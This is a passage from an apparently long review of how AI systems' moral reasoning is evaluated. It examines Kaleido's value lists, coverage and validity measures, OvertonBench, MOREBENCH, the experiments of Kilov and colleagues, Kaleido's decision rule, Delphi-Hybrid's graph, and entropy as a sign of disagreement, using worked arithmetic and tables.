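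Together, these results suggest that switching languages changes what a model cites without reliably bringing it closer to what local people would cite. ValuePrism's situations and considerations are all in English, so a Kaleido list translated into Hindi would still contain considerations learned from English data. A current model asked to write the list in Hindi from the start would probably produce a different one, but someone would still have to check it with Hindi speakers.

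### A teacher model in place of a crowd

As a source, GPT-4 has one advantage over Norm Bank's crowdworkers, because a list, unlike a label, can include opposing views. GPT-4 can list a consideration without endorsing it or counting how many people do, and its training data contains far more moral argument than a few hundred annotators could supply. The survey also gives fair evidence that the considerations make sense to both liberal and conservative Americans.

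The narrowness has become harder to see, though. Researchers can describe a crowd, and if they find it too American, they can recruit in other countries and compare the answers. They can't do this with GPT-4's list, which reflects the writing of a vast number of people and the choices OpenAI made in training. Nor can they ask those people whether they meant what the model took from their writing. Anything GPT-4 tends to omit is also hard to catch later, because its lists were used to train Kaleido, which then labelled the values of Reddit users, and Fu and colleagues scored their models against the same lists in 2026. A reason that GPT-4 never generated could be missing at every step without lowering any score.

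Replacing the crowd with a teacher model has therefore mostly shifted the objection, from whose verdicts Delphi repeated to whose reasons Kaleido lists and in whose words. The new problem is milder, because readers can add a reason missing from a list but can't see the disagreement behind a label. The most effective remedy so far, Dynamic Moral Profiling, worked by feeding in reasons that people had written, so it matters again which people wrote them. Sorensen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they hoped to repeat their survey outside the United States. It would be a much better test if it also asked participants for their own considerations before showing them GPT-4's.

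## Checking whether the list is complete, relevant and fairly balanced

Once researchers have people's own considerations for a situation, two fractions describe how well a model's list matches them. Wu and Bodhwani define both in their October 2026 survey. Call the set of considerations that people hold H and the set on the model's list M. Then

coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|

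where |M ∩ H| counts the considerations in both sets. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that appear on the list, and validity is the share of the list that people hold.

Suppose interviews about the lie to a friend produce eight considerations, and a model lists six, five of which match. Coverage is 5/8, or 0.63, and validity is 5/6, or 0.83. Now the model adds six more items, only one of which matches a reason that an interviewee gave. Coverage rises to 6/8, or 0.75, but validity drops to 6/12, or 0.50, because half the list is now padding. Training that rewards coverage but not validity, like that of Fu and colleagues, does not discourage this padding.

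Both fractions depend on how items are matched. For example, near-duplicates such as honesty and truthfulness inflate validity if each counts as a hit. Both also depend on the source of H. Sorensen and colleagues show that Kaleido can trade one fraction for the other by loosening or tightening its thresholds, but their H is GPT-4's list, so the fractions measure agreement with GPT-4.

To check coverage, Sorensen and colleagues used a human source instead, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Delphi team had used to look for bias. They extracted 41 rights from the declaration, had a program find the 20 closest entries in ValuePrism for each, and judged by hand whether any of those entries expressed the right. They found 40 of the 41. That is reassuring about the dataset's vocabulary, but a right passed if it appeared anywhere among 218,000 items. The check doesn't test whether,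 for example, the right to privacy appears when someone describes reading a partner's messages.

### How well relevance scores track people

Kaleido uses a relevance score to choose which candidates to list. Since the model learned relevance from GPT-4's choices, Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the score also predicts what people find relevant. They asked 18 people about each of 700 considerations and compared the percentage who called it relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31 for the five model sizes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

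These correlations are far too high to be due to chance, but they are weak. A correlation of 0.3 means that the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's answers. Larger models did no better. The 11-billion-parameter version had the lowest correlation, and Sorensen and colleagues suspect this is because its scores were very confident.

The test probably understates the model's performance somewhat. Eighteen answers per item give only a rough percentage. If the 700 items came mostly from GPT-4's own lists, as they did in the team's test of valences, nearly all were at least fairly relevant, which leaves little variation to predict. The score may well separate honesty from economic well-being better than it ranks honesty against trust, but users are likely to read it as a ranking.

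### False balance

A model that lists reasons for and against an action may invent a side by contriving reasons that no reasonable person would give. Journalists call this false balance, and the usual example is news coverage that gave doubters of global warming as much space as climate scientists. ValuePrism carried this risk from the start because GPT-4's instructions asked for values that oppose one another.

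To check for false balance, Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 situations by hand, ten bad actions and ten good ones, each so clear that they could think of no reasonable consideration on the other side. Kaleido listed no considerations in support of the bad actions or against the good ones. The team rightly call this limited evidence.

If Kaleido invented a reason in 14% of such cases, it would still pass all 20 about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of that size. The bigger problem is that the developers picked situations with no other side at all, which are the easiest to get right. False balance is more likely when a weak reason exists and a model exaggerates it. The paper's sample outputs include a possible example. For "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times", Kaleido lists a "duty to express displeasure" in support of the honking. Many drivers would sympathise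 with the honking, but few would say they had a duty to do it.

The 20 cases also can't detect the opposite mistake, which is leaving out a real minority view because the action sounds bad. A model that never listed anything in favour of a violent-sounding action would pass all ten bad cases but fail on killing a bear to save a child.

The evidence that Kaleido responds to context is similarly limited. Sorensen and colleagues say that they didn't cherry-pick the "Leticia kisses Marco" example, in which the scores for consent and health change with the added facts, and that they saw the same behaviour elsewhere, but they describe this as a qualitative check. Delphi's developers scored their model on 259 situations with varied context. Kaleido's main experiments include no such score, and they don't test whether two wordings of the same facts produce the same list, which is the concern behind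 the reliability objection.

### OvertonBench: how many people's views a response covers

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful measurement of coverage so far. Its test, OvertonBench, studies ordinary language models' responses to contested questions, not lists of values. However, it avoids the main weakness of the ValuePrism survey because people wrote down their own view before they read anything a model had written. Fu and colleagues later used OvertonBench, under the name OP-Bench, to test their small models.

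The team recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political disputes such as gun control and 45 were about subjects such as work, religion and family. Each person completed the same tasks for three questions.

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read responses from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each one represented their perspective.
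3. They voted on at least ten views that other participants had written, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

A program grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. As in Fu and colleagues' test, the score is the share of viewpoints whose group gives an average rating of at least 4, but here people gave the ratings instead of a judge model. On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. A response that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. The team also calculated a score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which would be about 0.66 for this response.

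| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Viewpoints weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A response that covers one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest viewpoint) |
| Lowest model, Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Highest model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Best of all eight responses for each viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |

No model covered half of the viewpoints. Asking a second model helps, but all eight responses together still missed almost a third. In the weighted column, a response that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored higher than seven of the eight models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group rate more unevenly, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

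The absolute scores need careful interpretation because a person can find her reason in a response and still give it a 3 if the response leans the other way or mentions her view in half a sentence. About 60 people answered each question. Roughly half of them were in the largest group, and the rest fell into six or seven groups on average, which leaves about four people per group. One person's rating can therefore decide whether a minority view counts as covered.

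No model was best on every subject. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the political questions and significantly below average on the others, and DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. But since scores varied by subject, a list that tests well on one kind of dilemma may not be reliable on another.

Repeating such a study for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings instead. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting scores and the human ones. That figure overstates how well the method works, because they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and left the other seven in place. When all eight models are ranked by Gemini's predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked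 seventh on the human ratings and first on Gemini's. This comparison uses only 15 questions, and the human scores on them are close together, but it is a reason to prefer people as judges of coverage for now.

OvertonBench measures coverage but not validity. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people judge political answers, objects that the score always improves as a response adds perspectives. In practice, including one group's view may lower another group's approval, and a longer response is harder to read. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes coverage measures for not showing which topics a model leaves out. A score of 0.39 could mean that a model misses views at random or that it misses the same religious ones every time.

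Models also cover less when the prompt reveals the user's own belief. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* by breaking natural online discussions into separate claims and counting how many of them a model's response included. This bears on the reliability objection. If someone asks about "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" and adds that she is sure she did the right thing, she may get a shorter list of reasons against it than someone who asks only about the lie, although the facts are the same.

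### Grading the reasoning against experts' criteria

Most people know only some of the considerations that bear on a hard case, so a list could match the public's views and still miss something important. *MOREBENCH* (2025) uses experts as the reference. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios, 23,018 in total, and a second expert reviewed each set. The scenarios average 195 words. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness, and in others an AI system is in charge of a decision.

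Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A response earns points by doing what the positive criteria describe and avoiding what the negative ones describe, and its score is the share of available points it earns. Another language model grades the responses. No criterion rewards a particular verdict, so the team checked that the rubric was neutral. Experts wrote pairs of high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. Expert reasoning of about 500 words also fell well short of full marks.

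The team graded the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers.

| What the criteria check | Average share satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1%, 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6% | 32.1%, 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% | 26.9%, 65.1% |
| Helping the person see the available options | 50.1% | 27.0%, 71.1% |
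| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0%, 85.5% |

The first row comes closest to a list of considerations. It measures a kind of coverage, with experts as H. On average, the models left out almost half of what the experts thought a good answer should notice. In a scenario about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not mention the patients. The models did much better at avoiding harm, which the team attributed to developers' emphasis on safety.

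These percentages partly measure how much reasoning a model writes out. In several model families a smaller model beat the largest one, which the team attributes to small models writing out more of their reasoning and so meeting more criteria. Kaleido's human raters also favoured longer lists. The models are from 2025, and for the commercial ones the team could mostly see only summaries of the reasoning. Current models may do better, but their scores would need the same correction for length to be informative.

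The project also tested 150 scenarios in which models had to reason within a given moral theory. They satisfied 65.9% of the criteria for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% for utilitarianism, compared with 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for a theory that bases morality on mutually advantageous agreements. These gaps are modest, but a list can be unbalanced without containing a false item if it covers duties and outcomes more fully than what a kind or honest person would do.

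### What verdict tests leave out

Few evaluations use experts' rubrics. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 evaluations, all but one of which required a verdict from the model. Fifty-two compared the model's answers with reference answers, often crowdworkers' judgments. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Ten checked whether a verdict was reasonable rather than whether it matched a reference answer. Three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. The clearest of these was ClarifyDelphi, which returns a question along with Delphi's label.

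A model can pass a verdict-matching test on the white lie by returning "it's okay", whether it gave honesty less weight than other considerations or left it out. These two models would give different verdicts on a lie about something serious. No paper in the review tested whether a model's stated justification produced its verdict. A model that generates considerations is an improvement here because people can inspect each consideration.

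Snoswell and colleagues also found that almost every evaluation gave models a tidied-up case, with the morally important facts in plain view and little else. This finding applies to lists as much as to labels. The researchers compare such evaluations to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. The exception they identify is a set of text-based games where the model has to pick out what matters from a stream of description. Tidy cases don't test what they call moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which facts in a situation count morally.

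### The two experiments by Kilov and colleagues

All three reviewers, with two other colleagues, set out to measure how much the tidying helps. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six language models and a group of people the same short stories and the same five tasks:

1. identify the morally relevant features of the story,
2. divide 100 points among them by importance,
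3. explain why each one matters,
4. reach an overall judgment, and
5. name any further information that would help.

The 12 stories in the first experiment came from four published collections, including Moral Stories, which had also supplied part of Norm Bank. The researchers recruited 22 people online, who each wrote about three stories, and kept the best human answer to each story. Then 590 other people, who were not a group of experts, compared answers two at a time and said which was better on each task.

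The researchers turned these choices into a strength β for each system. The chance that raters prefer system A to system B is

P(A beats B) = e^βA ÷ (e^βA + e^βB)

and the human answers have β = 0. A model with β = 0.33 therefore wins 58% of its comparisons with people, and one with β = −0.35 wins 41%.

No model did significantly worse than people on any task in this experiment. Four of the six models did better than people at identifying relevant features, four at naming missing information, and three at weighing the features. Only one did better at explaining why features matter, and only one at reaching a conclusion.

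The second experiment used 12 new stories. The researchers started from 351 unpublished narratives about everyday life, chose 30, and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded wording that might hint at the right response. An independent moral philosopher then picked the 12 best. The stories mix relevant facts with irrelevant details, and no model could have seen them in training. The team also added the best answer from professional philosophers for each story and recruited 586 new raters.

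| | Identifying features: published stories | Identifying features: new stories | Weighing features: published stories | Weighing features: new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no clear difference | 0.28 | no clear difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.24 | no clear difference | 0.25 | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
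| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | −0.21 | no clear difference | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Philosophers | not included | no clear difference | not included | no clear difference |

The models lost every advantage they had over lay people on the first two tasks. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became significantly worse than lay people at identifying features, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had been level with lay people, fell below them. The systems did not differ in explaining reasons or reaching a conclusion. The exception to the general decline was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which still did better than lay people at naming missing information. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that the raters were members of the public, who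 may not rate highly what philosophers do well.

Kilov and colleagues attribute the reversal to how vignettes are written. A vignette's writer has already chosen the facts that matter, cut the others, and often used words such as "betray" or "vulnerable" that point to the important ones, so a model only has to elaborate. In an unedited story, the model has to find the one sentence that matters among several that don't. The 2024 and early-2025 models in this study were worse at this than at writing fluently about a feature once they had it.

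The explanation is plausible, but the design doesn't isolate it. The new stories differed from the old ones in three ways: they were unfamiliar, neutrally worded and full of distracting detail. Different people also wrote the human answers in the two experiments. If the second group wrote better answers, every model would look worse by comparison, and the first experiment had no philosophers to provide a common baseline. GPT-4o, which rewrote the new stories, was not among the models that fell below people on them, which may or may not be a coincidence.

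The raters also agreed only moderately. On average, 72% to 73% of them sided with the majority on a given comparison, while random choices would produce a little over 60%. Each experiment used 12 stories, all about relations between individuals, so the safest conclusion is that ready-made cases make models look better at noticing what matters than they are, by an amount this study can't determine.

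### What this means for a one-line situation

Kaleido's usual input contains even less irrelevant detail than a published vignette. In "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", the first three words point to honesty and the rest points to the friend's well-being, so the person who wrote it has already picked out the relevant details. A model that returns honesty and well-being has shown that it can name and expand on these considerations, which is useful but easier than noticing them.

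An unedited account of the same lie would include more detail. A man shows a friend the speech he has written for his sister's wedding. It is late, the kitchen is a mess, they have been arguing about the train times, and he mentions that his new employer will be among the guests. The speech contains a joke about his sister's first marriage. The friend tells him it is lovely. The employer and the joke make this lie worse than most, because he will suffer the consequences tomorrow and his sister may be hurt too. If the user shortens the account to one line, the model receives neither fact, and even a list with perfect coverage and validity for that line would be incomplete for the wedding.

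The context objection still applies in a changed form. Delphi could misjudge a case because the text left something out, and a list of considerations can be incomplete for the same reason, even if it covers everything in the text. A general model that reads the whole account avoids losing details to shortening, but it then has to pick out what is relevant, which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had trouble doing in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment. Whether the models of late 2026 still struggle with this is an open question, and the obvious way to settle it would be to repeat the experiment with current models and more stories.

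The system could instead ask the user for the missing facts. Naming missing information was the only task on which at least one model beat people in both experiments, and ClarifyDelphi had already shown in 2022 that a system can learn to ask for the fact most likely to change a label. For the wedding speech, "What did you lie about?" and "What happens if he believes you?" would recover both missing facts in two short replies. Kaleido can mark a consideration as "either", which suggests that something is unresolved, but it doesn't ask questions. It would be easy to use existing parts to build a system that returns such questions with its list and revises the list after the user answers.

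## Checking what happens when the list is turned into a verdict

A list of considerations leaves the decision to the reader, but the reader or a program often needs a single answer. The friend in the kitchen has to say something about the wedding speech, and a content filter has to pass a sentence or block it. Turning the list into a verdict brings back the averaging objection, because Kaleido's list shows both honesty and the friend's feelings, but a verdict worked out from that list can hide one of them again.

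### Kaleido's decision rule

Sorensen and colleagues write that they built Kaleido to model values and not to make judgments, but they also give a rule that turns its list into a verdict:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

The sum runs over every consideration v on the list for an action a. R(v|a) is the relevance score of v, and V(v|a) is its valence, given as three probabilities (supports, opposes, either). The rule therefore produces three totals, and the largest gives the verdict.

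The scores that Sorensen and colleagues published for "biking to work instead of driving" are enough to work this out by hand. Each cell below is a relevance score multiplied by one of the three valence probabilities.

| Consideration | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | 0.260 | 0 | 0.740 |
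| Environmental sustainability | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Health and fitness | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to a clean environment | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.129 | 0.010 | 0.851 |
| Convenience | 0.029 | 0.735 | 0.216 |
| Duty to promote health | 0.980 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.368 | 0.745 | 1.807 |
| Share of all three totals | 67.8% | 9.4% | 22.8% |

The verdict favors cycling by a wide margin. If a user doesn't care about convenience and sets its weight to zero, the shares become 76.9% for, 0.1% against and 22.9% either, so nearly all the opposition came from that one item.

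If a user who doesn't care about the environment sets "environmental sustainability" to zero, support only falls from 67.8% to 63.2%, because two other environmental items are still on the list. Setting all three to zero lowers support to 48.3%.

### What the weights measure

The formula weights values by relevance, which doesn't measure importance. Kaleido learned relevance from which considerations GPT-4 had attached to which situations, and its scores correlate only weakly with what people find relevant. Even a perfect relevance score would be the wrong weight. Honesty is clearly relevant to both a white lie about a haircut and a lie about a medical diagnosis, so it should score close to 1 in both cases, even though it matters more in the second.

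In the cycling case, the relevance scores are so close together that replacing them all with exactly 1 changes no share by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The rule therefore effectively counts items, and the count depends on how often the list includes the same thing under different names. Convenience would have to count about 7.6 times as much to turn the verdict against cycling. If the list had one environmental item and one health item, 3.3 times would be enough, even though the merits of cycling would be the same.

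Repetition can do more harm when the valences are also doubtful. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Sorensen and colleagues list efficiency as supporting the action and six items as opposing it: safety, rule-following, law-abiding behaviour, the right to safety, the right to life and physical integrity, and the duty to follow traffic laws. They give only the most probable valence for each item, but if the relevance scores are close to 1, the rule would weigh heavily against driving at the speed limit, partly on the ground that it breaks the law.

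Adding values up is technically compatible with value pluralism, because honesty and kindness remain distinct values when they are summed. But it sets an exchange rate between values, so that enough gain on one can make up for any loss on another, and Kaleido's rule sets that rate at roughly one for one. This fits badly with Sorensen and colleagues' own framework, which defines duties as reasons that can be weighty and that competing concerns don't easily override. In the cycling case, the duty to promote health has the same weight as convenience, 0.98.

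Kaleido's rule sums weights left over from a filter that was meant to keep irrelevant items off the list, so nobody has judged how much each item matters in the case. A defender of the rule could reply that pluralists have to decide too. Someone who tells the white lie has in some sense judged that kindness outweighed honesty this time, and a sum is one way to write that down. But this reply works only when the weights come from a judgment about the case.

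Adding is also only one way to combine the items. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares methods for settling disagreements between groups, combines the items on one of Kaleido's lists in two ways. In the story, Jake is having trouble with his girlfriend, and his friend Owen thinks of sending her flowers in Jake's name. Kaleido's list includes the duty to protect Jake's emotional well-being, which supports the plan, and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived, which opposes it. Both methods used each consideration's relevance as its voting power. The sum came out against sending the flowers, while the Nash product, which multiplies the outcomes for each party instead of adding them, came out in favour.

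Adding the scores and multiplying them can favour different options, because multiplying heavily penalises any option that leaves one party with almost nothing. Suppose that telling a friend the truth scores 10 for honesty, 9 for trust and 1 for the friend's feelings, and that lying scores 5, 5 and 8. The sums are 20 and 18, so adding favours the truth. The products are 90 and 200, so multiplying favours the lie. Choosing the formula is therefore a moral choice that is not on the list.

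### The defence: a verdict that users can inspect and change

Sorensen and colleagues defend the rule as interpretable and steerable. A user can see how much each value contributed to the result and can exclude any value by setting its weight to zero.

This improves on Delphi, which would return a label for cycling to work without any way to find out that convenience was the only consideration against it. Here a reader can find that out from a table in a minute. The criticisms above were possible only because the scores are public and the arithmetic is simple, as Sorensen and colleagues claim for their rule.

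Steering answers the averaging objection only for users who set their own weights, because their verdicts reflect their priorities and aren't presented as everyone's. Users who leave the weights alone get a count of the listed values, in which a value counts for more if GPT-4 happened to list it under several names. Users who do steer have to spot every duplicate themselves, and setting a weight to zero removes a value when they may only have wanted it to count for less. They can choose other weights, but they would have to know that convenience needs a weight of 7.6, not 2, to make a difference.

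### Accuracy on Norm Bank

Sorensen and colleagues compared the rule's verdicts with the crowdworkers' labels in Norm Bank, Delphi's training set. Kaleido had not trained on those labels. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that matched the labels.

| Source within Norm Bank | Always giving the commonest label | Kaleido's rule | The same, after adjustment | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |
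| ETHICS | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Bias Frames | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |

Delphi scores highest on every dataset, as expected, since it was trained on over a million examples in this format. It is more informative to compare Kaleido's rule with always giving the most common label. The rule beats that baseline by about 25 points on ETHICS and Moral Stories, where every case is either right or wrong, and by 1.5 points on Social Chemistry, which makes up most of Norm Bank.

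The adjustment in the fourth column is a logistic regression, a small statistical model trained to predict Norm Bank's labels from Kaleido's outputs. It adds 14.8 points on Social Chemistry, so the outputs contain useful information that the plain rule fails to capture.

Part of the misreading probably comes from the third class. Social Chemistry's neutral label covers matters that are up to the person, while Kaleido's nearest equivalent, "either", means that a consideration could point both ways depending on the facts. Eating an apple is up to the person, but health is a clear reason to do it and there is little reason not to, so the rule would call it good. The rule doesn't measure how much a reason matters, so it can't separate good deeds from harmless ones.

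Kaleido does better when a question involves a single value. In one part of the ETHICS benchmark, a model has to say which of two scenarios is more pleasant. Sorensen and colleagues framed this for Kaleido as a question about the value of pleasure, and it was right 76.5% of the time, against 59.4% for ChatGPT, which had examples in its prompt. On everyday questions of right and wrong, which involve many values at once, ChatGPT was right 80.3% of the time and Kaleido 71.5%. These results fit the idea that Kaleido's individual valences are decent and its weakness is in combining them, though the two tests differ in other ways too.

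The Norm Bank score measures agreement with a pooled crowd, so a rule that scored 100% would be fully open to the averaging objection. This limits how much a low score should count against the rule, but a verdict isn't better just because it departs from the crowd. Kaleido's departures seem to come mostly from counting and from the mismatch of classes, and neither is a moral reason to disagree.

### Delphi-Hybrid's graph

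Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, took another route to a verdict with Delphi-Hybrid. They represent its partial judgments as a graph in which each point is one judgment (positive, negative or neutral) and each line connects two judgments that clash.

For "shooting a bear to save your child", Delphi labels "shooting a bear" negative and "save your child" positive. It also labels the whole phrase and GPT-3's paraphrases of it. For the ten general rules, such as "do not kill", a model called COMET lists likely motives and effects of the action, and a program then searches that list for morally loaded terms. If the terms suggest protecting life more strongly than killing, for example, the judgment from that rule is neutral.

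The program draws a line between two judgments in three situations: they apply the same moral idea and give different answers, one should follow from the other and doesn't, or the two are fundamentally in tension. A solver then decides which judgments to keep by maximising

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, with xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if judgment i is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and wᵢ is its weight. Each line between two clashing judgments has a variable xᵢⱼ, which can be 1 only if at least one of the two is dropped. Delphi's labels for the whole sentence and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. The general rules and Delphi's labels for the parts have a weight of 1.

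Dropping a judgment therefore lowers the score by its weight and raises it by one point for each clash removed. A label of weight 3 is dropped only if it clashes with more than three of the judgments that are kept. On its own, Delphi labelled "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but its labels for two paraphrases were negative, as were those from the rule against killing and several others, so the majority vote was negative.

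This procedure works well when Delphi gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, because at least one answer is a mistake and it makes sense to drop the odd one out. But in the conflict between killing the bear and saving the child, both judgments are right as far as they go, and a pluralist would want to keep both. The solver can't tell these two kinds of conflict apart, so it can discard a real value because too few other judgments in the graph support it. The number of supporting judgments again depends on the engineers, who built several versions of each moral rule, each of which adds its own judgment.

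Jiang and colleagues chose the weights of 3, 1 and 1 because they worked best on development data, a set of examples reserved for tuning. For the final test, they used difficult queries from the public demo, each with five annotators, and counted the majority answer as correct, even on the subset where the five disagreed. They defend accuracy as a basis for finding the model that "best reflects average human judgement, especially in morally ambiguous cases". The averaging objection is to this goal.

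Jiang and colleagues suggest that the graph itself could be the output. It would then show a negative judgment and a positive one for the bear and mark the tension between them, which readers of Kaleido's list have to notice for themselves. Kaleido's explanations would still be easier to argue with, because the graph contains verdicts on fragments, not reasons. The published evaluation covers only the final label, so it can't show whether people would find the graph useful.

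### Entropy as a sign of disagreement

There is a cheaper way to keep some of the disagreement, which is to give the verdict along with a warning when it was close. Kaleido's three shares make this possible through their entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy H is 0 if one share is 100% and reaches its maximum, 1.58, if all three are equal. Sorensen and colleagues reasoned that when values support different decisions, a person's decision depends on which value they put first, so people should disagree more on cases with high entropy.

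They tested this on two datasets. MoralChoice has 680 scenarios marked as highly ambiguous and 687 marked as low in ambiguity. For Social Chemistry, crowdworkers had estimated what share of people would agree with each judgment, and the team compared cases estimated at 99% or more to those below 50%. In both, higher entropy went with ambiguous or controversial cases, although nobody had trained Kaleido to detect either.

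This is the most promising result in the Kaleido paper for anyone worried about averaging, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. The Social Chemistry test leaves out everything between 50% and 99%, where a lot of ordinary disagreement lies. Its labels are also guesses about what other people think, not counts of people who disagreed. Finally, the team chose the cut-off between "high" and "low" entropy that best separated the groups, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

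Entropy also rates cycling to work as more contentious than an evenly balanced white lie. Cycling has an entropy of 1.19, while a pure dilemma, with one value fully in favour and an equal one fully against, has an entropy of exactly 1. Cycling scores higher because its "either" share adds to the spread. Sorensen and colleagues left that share out when they scored the rule on ETHICS and Moral Stories. Doing the same here gives 0.53 for cycling and still 1 for the dilemma, which is a more sensible ranking.

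The warning also reflects only the reasons on the list. If GPT-4 leaves out the reason a minority would give, the remaining reasons agree, the entropy is low, and the user sees a confident verdict on a case that divides people.

General language models don't output shares of this kind, but researchers can ask the same question many times and measure the spread of the answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 15 runs per scenario. The first run gives the baseline verdict, and the other 14 are used to calculate entropy, a measure of the spread. The more a model's answers varied on a scenario, the more likely it was to change its verdict when the researchers altered the text, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Entropy therefore indicates how stable a model's verdict is. A study of medical decisions has directly tested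 whether it also shows how much people disagree.

### Twelve models and 25 physicians

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas and put them to 12 language models and 25 US physicians. Their test, clinical VALUEPRISM, is unrelated to Kaleido's training set of the same name. It uses the four values commonly used in medical ethics, which are deliberately left unranked: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to others).

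Each dilemma describes a patient and offers two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones. Physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed and edited 24 of the remaining 50. Each physician in the panel answered every case once. Each model answered every case ten times in free text, and a second model extracted the recommendation from each answer.

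The models' explanations covered both sides well. Chandak and colleagues sorted the values in each case by the recommendation they favour, calculated the share that a response mentioned on each side, and averaged the two shares. A response on the psychiatric case that discussed beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy but not justice would score ½ × (2/2 + 1/2) = 0.75. The average score over all models was 0.86.

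A second score, for emphasis, reflects how many sentences a response gives each value. The average here was 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may write more about the values behind their own choice. That may be true, but emphasis scores would tend to be lower than coverage scores even for an even-handed response, because one sentence on a value earns full marks for coverage and usually less for emphasis.

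A score of 0.86 is also much easier to reach here than a high score on a test like OvertonBench, because there are only four values to mention, whereas OvertonBench takes its views from the public.

In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The median entropy of their answers was 0.855, which corresponds to a vote of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy over ten answers was zero, and a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases.

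The small variation in the models' answers showed almost no relationship to the physicians' disagreement. The average correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy across the cases was −0.005. Asking a model about a case ten times would therefore not show a user whether the case was controversial. Russo and colleagues found something similar for Reddit dilemmas, where models mostly settled on one verdict even when people were evenly divided.

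The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because it sets ten answers from one system against single answers from 25 people, and a physician who faced the same case ten times would probably repeat herself too. But because physicians are split, patients who ask different doctors or get a second opinion may hear the other recommendation. Consistency is no fault in an individual adviser, but one model can advise a very large number of patients and may give them all the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a deployment monoculture.

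They also checked whether the models were consistent because they had been forced to choose. Without the instruction to pick an option, ten of the models still recommended one of the two in about 99% of responses, even though they had named the competing values. Their recommendations were just as consistent as before.

**What the choices imply.** From the choices, Chandak and colleagues estimated how much each value weighs with each model and physician:

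logit p = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

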